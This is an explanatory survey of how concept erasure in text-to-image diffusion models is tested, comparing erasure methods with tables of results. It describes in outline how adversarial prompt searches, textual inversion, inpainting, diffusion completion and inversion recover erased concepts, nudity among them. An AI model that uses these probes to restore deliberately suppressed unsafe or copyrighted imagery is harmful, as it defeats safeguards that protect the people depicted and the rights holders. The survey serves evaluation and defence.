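# Testing whether a generative model has lost a concept: why one test is not enough and how to combine several

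## What does it mean to remove a concept from an image generator?

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description. Developers train these models on large collections of captioned images from the internet, and the trained models can depict things the developers would rather keep out, such as nudity, a living artist's style or a copyrighted character. Concept erasure means changing a trained generative model, or the way it runs, so that it stops producing a chosen concept, called the target concept. The model is called the original model before the change and the erased model afterward.

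Developers were dissatisfied with two older remedies. One was a filter that blocked explicit images, which came with the first release of Stable Diffusion, the openly available model used in most of this research. Users could switch the filter off because the code was public. The other was to retrain the model on cleaner data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Their own method cut the count to 134 with only 1,000 small training steps. They also argued that it removed the concept permanently, even for a user who has the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

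Later researchers have repeatedly brought supposedly erased concepts back by other means. Whether an erasure can be permanent depends on how the model makes pictures and which part of the model the erasure changed.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion has three parts: a text encoder, which turns the prompt into lists of numbers (embeddings), a denoising network of a type that engineers call a U-Net, and a decoder. The U-Net does not work on pixels. It works on a latent, a compressed array of numbers from which the decoder reconstructs the full image. Training begins with forward noising, which takes the latent $z_0$ of a real picture and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

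$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the step number $t$ rises, so $z_t$ contains less of the picture at each step. At $\alpha_t = 0.25$, the picture is multiplied by 0.5 and the noise by about 0.87. At the last step, $T$, $z_t$ is almost all noise. The U-Net takes in $z_t$, $t$ and the caption's embedding $c$, and returns an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$ of the noise, where $\theta$ is the U-Net's weights. The training loss is the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise.

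Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise $z_T$ and removes a little at each step. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, used 50 steps and a common update rule, DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models):

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_t, \qquad \hat z_0 = \frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

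Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's noise prediction at step $t$, and $\hat z_0$ is the clean latent that this prediction implies, obtained by solving the mixing formula for $z_0$. The update scales $\hat z_0$ to the signal level of the next step, $\alpha_{t-1}$, then adds back a smaller amount of the predicted noise. The last term adds fresh random noise $\epsilon_t$, scaled by $\sigma_t$. When $\sigma_t = 0$, no randomness enters after the start, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture.

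Text enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. There, each region of the half-finished image has a query $q$, and each token (a word or part of a word) of the prompt has a key $k = W_k c$ and a value $v = W_v c$, where $W_k$ and $W_v$ are matrices of trained weights. The layer's output is proportional to $\mathrm{softmax}(qk^{T})\,v$, so a region receives more of a token's value when its query matches that token's key better. The other layers don't receive the prompt directly, but they also store a lot of visual knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar images of a car, made from different prompts, and found that cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention, which relates parts of the image to one another, contributed to the car's features in both cases.

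One more device strengthens the grip of the text. During training, developers drop the caption at random, so that the same network can predict noise with a prompt or without one. Classifier-free guidance then combines the two predictions at every step of generation:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big]$$

The guidance scale $s$ is usually well above 1, and 7.5 is a typical value. Suppose that for one number in the latent the network predicts 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it. At $s = 7.5$ the guided prediction is 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40. Because guidance amplifies the difference the prompt makes, an erasure method can change the picture a lot by changing that difference slightly, while leaving the prediction without a prompt nearly unchanged.

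### What each erasure method changes

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) separates fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights over many small training steps, from closed-form editing, which computes new weights directly. Gandikota's 2023 method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), belongs to the first kind. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains a second copy so that its prediction for the target concept matches a reversed form of guidance:

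$$\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c,t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) - g\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\big]$$

The factor $g$ sets the strength. In the example above, with $g = 1$, training moves the prompted prediction from 0.14 toward a target of 0.06. If the unprompted prediction stays at 0.10, guidance now yields 0.10 − 7.5 × 0.04 = −0.20, so including the concept's name in the prompt steers the picture away from the concept. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, which suits a concept that depends on a name in the prompt, such as an artist's style. ESD-u trains only the other U-Net layers. It also affects prompts that never mention the concept, but erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from pictures in the manner of other artists.

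Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, changes nothing except the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$. It looks for new matrices $W$ that send each unwanted embedding $c_i$ to the output which the old matrices gave for a harmless substitute $c_i^*$ (say, "art", or an empty prompt), while the embeddings $c_j$ on a list to preserve keep their old output:

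$$\min_W \sum_{i}\lVert Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^{*}\rVert^2 + \sum_{j}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

This problem has an exact solution that takes less than a minute to compute. The edit redirects particular words and does not change the layers that form the image.

*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses that weakness with a method called RECE. RECE first applies UCE. It then solves for a new embedding $c'$ for which the edited matrices produce nearly the same keys and values as the original matrices produced for the concept's name, and erases $c'$ too. It runs this search and erasure three times for nudity and once for an artist's style. A penalty keeps $c'$ small so that the edit does not spoil unrelated images. RECE alters the same two matrices as UCE, and the whole procedure takes about three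 seconds.

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss, so the denoising network gets worse at reconstructing the concept. Lu and colleagues generated 500 images per concept with the original model and trained on them with the reversed loss. They trained for 60 steps, or 10 for two of the concepts, because longer runs degrade the model in general.

The Task Vector method reaches a similar result indirectly. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the U-Net to produce the target concept, record the change in its weights, and subtract a multiple of that change from the original weights. They use an empty caption throughout so that the edit does not depend on any particular wording. The edit covers the whole U-Net, although they sometimes leave selected layers unchanged to protect other concepts.

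STEREO also fine-tunes the model's weights. It first searches for adversarial prompts, which are optimised to bring the concept back, and then fine-tunes the model to be robust to them while trying to preserve its general usefulness.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (SLD; Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) leaves all the model's weights unchanged. At generation time, it adds a third noise prediction, conditioned on a description of the unwanted material, and subtracts a scaled version of that prediction from the guidance term. The correction acts only on the elements of the latent that the prompt would push toward the unwanted concept. It starts after a warm-up period, which protects the picture's composition. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete the extra term. Upman and colleagues (2026) add in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* that such interventions can be too coarse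 to separate a target from neighbouring concepts that look like it.

Methods from 2025 and 2026 make the edit in other places. *SuMa* (2025) maps the region of embedding space that captures a narrow concept onto a nearby one, *TEA* (2026) edits only the text encoder, and *VisualErase* (2026) targets the visual paths through which the concept forms. The older methods remain the standard points of comparison, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) compares its method with ESD-x, UCE and RECE.

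### The usual check

A tester prompts the erased model with the concept's name, generates a batch of images and uses a detector (a classifier or similarity score) to decide whether each image shows the concept. For objects, researchers commonly use ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on a fixed list of categories, and measure how often the target is its top prediction (top-1 accuracy). The alternative is CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and texts in a shared space. The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches a phrase such as "a picture of a garbage truck".

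Lu and colleagues applied both detectors to seven methods and 13 concepts (ten objects and three art styles). The last column covers concepts that nobody had tried to erase.

| Method | Part altered | Target concept, top-1 accuracy | Target concept, CLIP | Unrelated concepts, top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Cross-attention layers | 3.6% | 21.1 | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | U-Net except cross-attention | 1.0% | 20.9 | 70.4% |
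| UCE | $W_k$ and $W_v$ | 4.4% | 22.4 | 75.0% |
| RECE | $W_k$ and $W_v$ | 4.0% | 21.2 | 71.7% |
| Gradient ascent | Denoising network | 0.6% | 24.3 | 52.2% |
| Task Vector | U-Net | 2.2% | 23.1 | 60.4% |
| STEREO | Weights, by fine-tuning | 0.0% | 19.6 | 52.8% |

On the original model, the same detectors give about 78% and 30.2 for the target concepts, so all seven methods pass this check. The last column is needed because a model that produced only grey noise would also pass, with a score of zero on the target.

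CLIP scores are still near 20 when the classifier no longer detects the concept at all, so their informative range is narrow. The two detectors also rank the methods differently. Gradient ascent has the second-lowest accuracy in the table but the highest CLIP score, perhaps because a partial likeness can raise a CLIP score, whereas a classifier must assign a single label. The classifier also recognises some classes poorly even before erasure. In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images of each object, and ResNet-50 recognised only 15.6% of the original model's cassette players. The fall to 0.6% after erasure is therefore much weaker evidence of removal than the fall from 99.6% to 0.4% for French horns.

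Art styles are harder still to score. The same researchers asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely an image was to be by the same artist as five genuine works. Real works by that artist averaged 3.85, the original model's imitations 3.21, and real works by a different but similar artist 3.16. Images from ESD-x averaged 1.12. The drop is clear, but people rated the imitations and the similar artist's work almost the same, so the ratings don't give a sharp threshold for when a style is gone.

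Models erased with the same method can give very different test results. The ESD paper reports an average of 12.6% for ESD-u across ten object classes, while Lu and colleagues found 1.0% on a list that shares nine of those classes. The ESD paper used 1,000 training steps, while Lu and colleagues used 200 at twice the learning rate. Whatever the cause of the gap, each result applies to a particular erased model and only loosely to the method.

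### Three things that "removed" can mean

The ESD paper reports an attempt to erase "church" from an image generator using ESD-u. Afterwards, ResNet-50 still classified 54.2% of the images as churches, down from 73.8%. The crosses had disappeared, but the buildings remained. UCE reduced the figure to 8.4%, or 42 of 500 images.

The modest claim that a developer can make is output suppression, which means that the target concept no longer appears for the prompts that someone tried. Pham and colleagues put a claim of this type in a formula. Let $G(p)$ be the image that the model makes from prompt $p$, $U$ the set of images that show the concept, and $C$ a finite list of prompts. The quantity of interest is

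$$S_{\text{conditional}} = \max_{p\in C}\,P\big(G(p)\in U\big)$$

For the church, the evidence would be a published list of prompts, many images for each, a detector of known reliability, and scores for both the original and erased models. Besides the word "church", the list should include "cathedral", "chapel" and descriptions of a stone building with a steeple. ESD-u fails even on the word "church". UCE comes much closer, but its score guarantees nothing about prompts outside $C$. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that suppression under ordinary prompts shows that the model's outputs have changed, but leaves open whether the model would still respond to interventions on its internal activations.

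A far stronger claim is that nothing can make the model produce a church while its weights stay fixed. This would mean that the erased model holds no residual knowledge, which is information from which the target concept can still be produced. The claim covers every possible prompt, including nonsense strings and embeddings that match no word, as well as every starting noise, every half-finished picture and every change to the sampling procedure. A single clear image of a church refutes it. Failed attempts, however many, only make the claim more plausible, and how much more depends on how varied the attempts were.

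Pham and colleagues show how quickly an exhaustive search becomes infeasible, even when it covers only prompts. Their measure is the complexity of the simplest prompt that produces the concept with more than a small probability. To compute it, they built a toy diffusion model of handwritten digits that took a list of eight numbers as its prompt. They erased the digit 0 in two ways, by fine-tuning the model to draw other digits instead and by using a Task Vector. They then let each of the eight numbers take $L$ evenly spaced values and tried every combination, which makes $L^8$ prompts. For the fine-tuned model, the grid with $L = 5$ (390,625 prompts) already contained some that produced a 0 with very high probability. The Task Vector version kept the probability much lower on every grid they searched. The grid with $L = 6$ has 1,679,616 prompts, and larger grids soon became infeasible. The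 search didn't test prompts between the grid points, and a prompt for Stable Diffusion has far more than eight dimensions.

Nobody can try every route to an image of a church, so it helps to ask how a method suppresses the concept. Lu and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms. Guidance-based avoidance steers prompts for "church" toward other images, but churches remain likely outcomes of the denoising process. Destruction-based removal makes the model less likely to produce churches even without a prompt. The two can look identical in the usual check, but only destruction-based removal gives a reason to expect that untried routes will fail too, though it doesn't prove that they will.

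The remaining claim is that the erased model behaves like a retrained reference, a model trained from the start without the data to be forgotten. Pham and colleagues call this goal "model innocence". For the church, someone would have to remove every image of a church from the training set, train again, and then show that the two models behave alike across a wide range of prompts, with and without churches. Retraining would be expensive, as the cost of Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggests. It is also hard to define which data to remove, because a model may learn a concept from a large and unknown part of its data, as Gandikota and colleagues point out. Churches stand in the background of street scenes, wedding photographs and landscape paintings whose captions never mention them. The retrained reference is still an attractive standard of proof because it replaces an endless search with a comparison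 between two models.

That comparison does not settle the stronger question about routes. A model trained without images of churches has still been trained on towers, arched windows and stone halls, and a suitable prompt might combine them into something that a classifier labels "church". Pham and colleagues argue similarly that a sufficiently advanced model that has learned negation and the meaning of "safe for work" may be able to produce unsafe images. An erased model could therefore match its retrained reference exactly and still draw a recognisable church. Another erased model might never draw a church under any conditions but fail the comparison, for instance because it leaves an empty field where the reference would put an ordinary building.

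## Can different text bring the concept back?

The usual check is to prompt the model with the concept's name, and an erasure method can pass it by breaking the link between that name and the image. A probe tests whether the model can still be made to generate the concept after erasure. Text probes range from a synonym that anyone could type to a learned list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any word.

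### Descriptions without the name

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tried the simplest change, describing the concept instead of naming it. Their benchmark covers 206 concepts, including 79 everyday objects and 40 art styles. For a cat, the prompts range from the plain name through a compound ("cutecat") and a synonym ("kitten") to short and long descriptions that never use the word. They used ChatGPT to write the synonyms and descriptions, and checked with human evaluators that people understood them as intended. The probe needs no optimisation and no more access than an ordinary user has. It succeeds when a classifier finds the target in the image.

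The table shows how often the classifier found the erased object, averaged over the 79 categories. Each figure is 100 minus the published score, which is the percentage of images without the object. MACE, like UCE, edits cross-attention weights so that the concept's name leads to something else.

| Model | Name | Synonyms | Short descriptions | Long descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
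| ESD | 10.3% | 17.9% | 32.4% | 38.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 26.2% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 9.5% | 23.6% | 29.5% |

MACE looks almost perfect when the prompt contains the object's name, but with long descriptions it draws the object in 29.5% of images, or 38% of the original model's rate. UCE is the worst of the three methods when the prompt contains the name, but the best with long descriptions.

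The first row matters even more for art styles. A description can test an erasure only if the original model produces the concept from it. Given long descriptions, the original model produced the intended style in only 10.9% of images, compared with 67.8% when the prompt named the style. MACE's 6.9% under the same descriptions is therefore weak evidence of erasure. Some of those few detections may also be classifier errors.

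### Searching for words that work

People write descriptions that make sense to other people, and an image model may respond just as strongly to strings that don't. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, automated the search for such strings with a method called UnlearnDiffAtk. The tester needs the erased model's weights and a picture of the target concept, which can come from the internet. The method adds noise to the picture's latent, as in training, and looks for the text $c'$ that best helps the erased model predict that noise:

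$$\min_{c'}\; L(c'), \qquad L(c') = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\rVert^2$$

This is the ordinary training loss with the roles reversed: the weights $\theta$ stay fixed and the text changes. A low loss marks a promising prompt because a diffusion model can double as a classifier. If every caption is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives approximately

$$p(c_i\mid z) = \frac{\exp(-L(c_i))}{\sum_j \exp(-L(c_j))}$$

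The caption that best fits a picture is therefore the one with the smallest noise error. Strictly, the search should compare $c'$ with every rival caption $c_j$, which would be slow. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with an inequality that follows from the convexity of the exponential function:

$$\exp\big(L(c')-L(c_j)\big) \le \tfrac12\exp\big(2L(c')\big)+\tfrac12\exp\big(-2L(c_j)\big)$$

The second term does not depend on $c'$, so the search can ignore it and simply minimise $L(c')$.

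Gradient descent works on continuous quantities and words are discrete, so the method adjusts the token vectors and then maps them back to real tokens. The output is a short string, often nonsense, that the tester puts in front of an ordinary prompt. Another method from the same year, P4D, instead matches the erased model's noise predictions to those of the original model, so the tester needs both models.

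For each object or style, Zhang and colleagues used 50 prompts that the original model could draw. They identified objects with ResNet-50 and styles with a 129-class classifier. The results date from 2023 and cover early erasure methods. With ESD, the success rate rose from 14% to 60% for churches, from 4% to 54% for parachutes and from 2% to 24% for garbage trucks. For Van Gogh's style, it rose from 2% to 32% when Van Gogh had to be the classifier's first choice, and from 16% to 76% when he only had to be in its top three. The choice of criterion affects the results here more than most differences between methods do.

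The reported success rate also includes prompts that worked without any attack, so it combines failures on the usual check with failures under attack. UCE's rate for Van Gogh is 94%, three times ESD's. For UCE, 31 of the 50 prompts already produced the style and the search added 16. For ESD, one prompt already worked and the search added 15. UCE is still the weaker erasure, because the search succeeded on 16 of its 19 remaining prompts, compared with 15 of 49 for ESD.

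A tester without the weights can use Ring-A-Bell, from Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* It needs only a text encoder, such as the public CLIP encoder, and it prepares its prompts before it touches the target model. It starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, for instance landscapes with and without a mention of Van Gogh's style. If $f$ is the text encoder, the average difference over $N$ pairs gives a direction for the concept:

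$$\hat c = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(P_i^{\text{with}})-f(P_i^{\text{without}})\big]$$

The method adds a multiple of $\hat c$ to the embedding of an ordinary prompt, then uses a genetic algorithm to search for a string of real tokens whose embedding is as close as possible to the result. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate strings, recombines the better ones and introduces random changes.

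The published success rates cover only nudity and violence. For cars and Van Gogh, Hsu and colleagues show example pictures in which ESD produces the erased concept again, so we know that recovery is possible but not how often it happens. On 95 nudity prompts, the attack raised ESD's rate from 12.6% to 35.8%. It also raised the original model's rate from 52.6% to 93.7%, so part of the increase comes from prompts that are more likely to produce nudity in any model. ESD's rate rose from 24% to 38% of the original model's, which means the attack did reduce ESD's protection, but by less than the raw rates suggest.

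### A word outside the vocabulary

Before a prompt reaches the text encoder, a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a table supplies one vector for each token. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the table has 49,408 vectors of 768 numbers each. A typed prompt can only fill each position with one of these vectors, so it cannot use any other point in the 768-dimensional space.

Textual inversion removes that limit. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced it for personalisation: a user supplies pictures of a particular object, and the method learns a "pseudo-word" for it that fits into ordinary sentences. The model's weights stay frozen. The method adds a placeholder token to the vocabulary and adjusts its vector $v$ until the model predicts the noise in the example pictures as well as possible:

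$$v^{*} = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\epsilon,t}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c(v),t)\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the latent of an example picture, $z_t$ is its noised version, and $c(v)$ is the text encoder's output for a prompt containing the placeholder. The objective is nearly the same as UnlearnDiffAtk's, but $v$ may take any value. A discrete search has to replace the vector that gradient descent finds with a real token, and even the nearest token may behave quite differently. Textual inversion keeps the vector.

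This freedom matters when testing a method like UCE, which redirects only the embeddings on a list. Other embeddings, such as those that RECE looks for, can still restore the concept. Perhaps no sentence produces such an embedding, but a learned vector may come close to it.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, turned textual inversion into a probe called Concept Inversion. They assumed a tester who has the erased model's weights, knows which erasure method was used, can collect a few example pictures from an image search, and has a fair amount of computing power. The tester may not change the weights, because fine-tuning on enough examples could easily reteach the concept.

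The researchers tested seven methods, all from September 2023 or earlier. They generated 500 images for each of ten object classes and recorded how often ResNet-50 ranked the erased object first. The average rose from 9.9% with the object's name to 57.9% with the learned word, compared with 77.9% for the original model. UCE rose from 2.9% to 59.4% and ESD from 0.2% to 60.1%. For styles, 50 participants compared images with five genuine works and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the style was the same. The average rose from 1.31 to 3.7, which was higher than the original model's score. This may be partly because the learned vector was fitted directly to example pictures, while the original model was prompted only with the artist's name.

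The learned words also worked when Pham and colleagues put them into the original model. They take this as evidence that the erasure methods had moved the concept to other embeddings without removing the model's ability to draw it. However, each learned word is a vector learned from pictures, so it may itself supply part of the concept.

### Erasure trained against text attacks

Once researchers had published these attacks, others began to use them as training material. RECE and STEREO both belong to this group. So does AdvUnlearn, which applies adversarial training: a search for inputs that defeat the model accompanies the updates to its weights. In outline, such methods try to solve a nested problem:

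$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{c'\in A}\;R(\theta,c')$$

$R$ measures how strongly the concept comes back under text $c'$, and $A$ is the set of inputs the training search can reach. In practice, neither search is exhaustive.

*VisualErase* gives the most recent comparison of how often each of these probes recovered Van Gogh's style. It counts a recovery when the style classifier ranks Van Gogh first.

| Model | Name | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion |
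|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 60% |
| ESD | 2% | 6% | 30% | 32% | 8% |
| RECE | 18% | 20% | 62% | 64% | 40% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 44% |
| STEREO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk figures for ESD exactly match those Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023, so they may be reused rather than newly measured. The more important results are for AdvUnlearn and STEREO, where discrete searches that once recovered the style for between a third and nearly all of the prompts now almost never recover it.

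RECE gained less. The natural comparison is with UCE, which the table leaves out. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the recovery rate under UnlearnDiffAtk was 26.8% for UCE and 7.2% for RECE, but under textual inversion it fell only from 71.2% to 58.2%. RECE searches for embeddings with a formula based on the two edited matrices, and an attack that uses the whole network can evidently find others.

This protection can damage neighbouring concepts. The model may still generate everyday scenes well but do worse on another artist's style or another celebrity's face. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this damage in STEREO and the related method SuMa to the erasure step that follows the search, because that step changes the weights without a firm limit on how far related concepts may move. They propose an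 erasure step with such a limit, which developers could combine with the existing search.

Training a model against text attacks also makes a low score on a text probe weaker evidence that the concept is gone. In 2023, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style for at least 32% of prompts on each of the four erased models it was tested on, so resistance to it would have been good evidence of deeper removal. Once a model has been trained to resist such searches, low scores are expected whether or not it can still draw the concept.

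AdvUnlearn scores 2% under UnlearnDiffAtk, but Concept Inversion recovers the style in 44% of cases, so the first test alone would suggest that the style has gone when much of it can be recovered. Concept Inversion reaches only 60% on the original model, which means AdvUnlearn retains almost three quarters of the original model's response. STEREO scores just 4% under Concept Inversion, but like AdvUnlearn, it was trained against searched tokens, so this result is better evidence of its resistance to text than of what remains in its weights.

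VisualErase's zeros are somewhat stronger evidence, because it was trained without searching for adversarial prompts or using attack-generated examples. But the developers produced these results themselves, for only one style, and an independent test with attacks designed for this model could lower the estimate of its robustness.

### When a text search fails

A search may fail because of its own limitations, even if the model can still produce the concept. Hsu and colleagues compared their genetic algorithm with PeZ, a gradient-based method for finding discrete prompts, using the same objective and settings. On the ESD model for nudity, the genetic algorithm succeeded for 35.8% of prompts and PeZ for 11.6%, slightly below the 12.6% for unmodified prompts. A tester who had only PeZ would have concluded that the erasure withstood the attack. The order reversed on a model protected by a negative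 prompt, where the genetic algorithm succeeded for 34.7% of prompts and PeZ for 56.8%.

Textual inversion can also fail because its training objective does not suit the defence. The ordinary version did not get past a negative prompt, a technique that replaces the unprompted prediction in classifier-free guidance with the prediction for the unwanted concept. Guidance then pushes the picture away from that concept at every step, and a vector trained without guidance does nothing to counter the push. Pham and colleagues instead trained the vector to make the guided prediction under the negative prompt match an unprotected model's guided prediction for the concept. Average recovery of the ten objects then reached 76.2%, close to the original model's 77.9%. The model was the same in both tests, so the first failure was not evidence that it had lost the objects.

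A larger space of inputs doesn't guarantee a better result either. In the Van Gogh table, Concept Inversion recovers the style from ESD in 8% of cases, while UnlearnDiffAtk recovers it in 32%. Against AdvUnlearn, Concept Inversion does better. Concept Inversion learns a single vector to represent the whole concept, while UnlearnDiffAtk keeps each original prompt and finds a separate addition for it. A continuous search can reach more inputs, but it may settle on a poor one. A tester who wants to rely on a failure to recover the concept therefore needs both kinds of search, each adapted to the defence.

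An average recovery rate can hide large differences between concepts. In the study by Pham and colleagues, recovery averaged 44.6% for Forget-Me-Not (FMN), which weakens the attention between the image and a concept's tokens, but it was 93.4% for parachutes and zero for churches and English springer spaniels. The zeros could mean that the model had lost the concepts, that the optimisation had failed, or that erasure had damaged the model more broadly. Broader damage is a serious possibility because Wei and colleagues found that their FMN models drew unrelated objects correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the unedited model.

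Even if every prompt in a test fails, the true success rate may not be zero. If the true rate were about 6%, 50 independently chosen prompts would still all fail roughly one time in twenty. This calculation applies only to prompts chosen and attacked in the same way, and it gives no bound for a prompt designed to succeed.

A failed search is still useful to a company that offers an image generator through a text box. If several well-adapted discrete searches fail to recover the concept, that is evidence that users with similar tools and effort will rarely recover it. Concept Inversion matters less in this setting because users cannot submit a learned vector. It matters a great deal when the model's weights are public, because anyone can then add a new entry to the vocabulary table.

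In either setting, a text search varies only one input to the denoising network. The network also receives a noisy latent, which can hold information about a picture that no prompt has described. On the same Van Gogh models, VisualErase's text-free probe recovered the style in 68% of cases for AdvUnlearn and 46% for STEREO.

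## Can a picture bring the concept back?

A tester can pass information about a picture to the erased model through the noisy latent. In inpainting, the tester hides part of an image of the concept and the erased model fills the gap. In diffusion completion, the original model starts a picture and the erased model finishes it. In diffusion inversion, the tester looks for a starting noise from which the erased model reproduces a whole given picture. These probes give the model different kinds of help, so the result means something different in each when the erased concept, such as a church, reappears.

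### Filling a hole

Lu and colleagues generated 512 by 512 pixel pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and covered the centre of each with a white square 225 pixels wide. An ordinary text-to-image model can fill such a gap without extra training. At every denoising step, the software overwrites the visible region with a noised copy of the original picture, so only the hidden region can change. The surroundings supply the layout, colours and lighting, but the model has to add whatever belongs in the middle.

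The table sets two scores for the completed pictures beside each model's accuracy on unrelated concepts in the usual check.

| Model | Target class, whole picture | CLIP, inside the square | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.7% | 29.5 | – |
| UCE | 69.1% | 26.9 | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 69.1% | 26.8 | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 68.5% | 23.9 | 70.4% |
| RECE | 68.2% | 26.3 | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 66.8% | 25.9 | 60.4% |
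| STEREO | 63.8% | 22.7 | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7% | 24.8 | 52.2% |

The whole-picture scores of the erased models lie within eight points of one another, although the same models range from 0.6% to 71.2% under textual inversion. The square covers only 19% of the picture, and a garbage truck with its middle missing still has wheels and a cab for the classifier to recognise. Lu and colleagues do not report the classifier's score when the square stays white, so we can't tell how much of gradient ascent's 61.7% comes from what the model generated in the square.

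The small differences that remain may have little to do with the target concept. Apart from RECE, the models rank in the same order as in the last column, so a model that draws worse in general also scores lower here. A badly drawn patch in the middle can confuse the classifier whether or not the model has lost the concept of a truck.

Measuring CLIP similarity only inside the square keeps the visible surroundings from affecting the score. On this measure, ESD-u moves from the middle of the group to second place, behind STEREO. The standard deviations are between 2 and 3.5 points, so the one-point gap between UCE and Task Vector means little. STEREO's 6.8-point gap from the original model is harder to dismiss.

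The surroundings still influence what the model draws. The Task Vector model, which largely resists textual inversion, filled in recognisable versions of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. But the picture around the gap already showed his swirls, and a model could continue them by matching local texture. The probe would give stronger evidence if the hidden region contained something the rest of the picture doesn't determine.

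### Finishing a picture that another model began

For diffusion completion, Lu and colleagues ran the original model for 5 or 10 of the usual 50 steps, then passed the latent to the erased model for the remaining steps. The latent is still very noisy then, but the early steps largely settle a picture's composition. The erased model therefore starts with a rough composition from the original model, which still has the concept, and has to supply the detail.

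With UCE, Van Gogh's style returned when the original model ran only the first five steps. With STEREO, erased concepts returned after ten, even though it resists text searches. Perhaps these edits act mainly at the start, turning the picture away from the concept before its layout has formed. Once the original model has started the picture toward the concept, the erased model can continue it.

How much a recovery means depends on the handover point. A handover at step 0 is the usual check, and one at step 50 would return the original model's picture. The probe also requires both models, but Stable Diffusion's original weights are public.

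### Running generation backwards

Diffusion inversion needs a finished picture and the erased model's weights. When $\sigma_t = 0$, the DDIM update adds no fresh noise, and solving it for the noisier latent gives

$$z_t = a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$$

$$a_t=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}, \qquad b_t=\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}-a_t\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}$$

The unknown $z_t$ stands on both sides, because the network can predict the noise in $z_t$ only once it has $z_t$. Standard DDIM inversion uses the prediction for the latent it already has:

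$$z_t \approx a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},c,t-1)$$

The tester encodes the picture as $z_0$, applies this formula repeatedly to reach $z_T$, and generates from $z_T$ in the normal direction to see whether the model reproduces the picture.

Each step introduces an error of $b_t$ times the difference between the two noise predictions. Suppose $\alpha$ falls from 0.36 to 0.25 in one step, which makes $a_t$ about 0.83 and $b_t$ about 0.20. If the network predicts 0.50 for one number in the known latent but would predict 0.60 at the correct $z_t$, the result for that number is off by about 0.02. The next step starts from this slightly wrong latent, so errors can accumulate.

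In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025), Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues used inversion to test nine erasure methods and six concepts, though not in every combination. They used Renoise, a more accurate variant that re-estimates the latent several times at each step, and gave the model each picture's caption. The regenerated pictures were close copies, with an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of pixel accuracy) between 27 and 34 decibels, or a typical error of 2% to 4.5% of the full brightness range.

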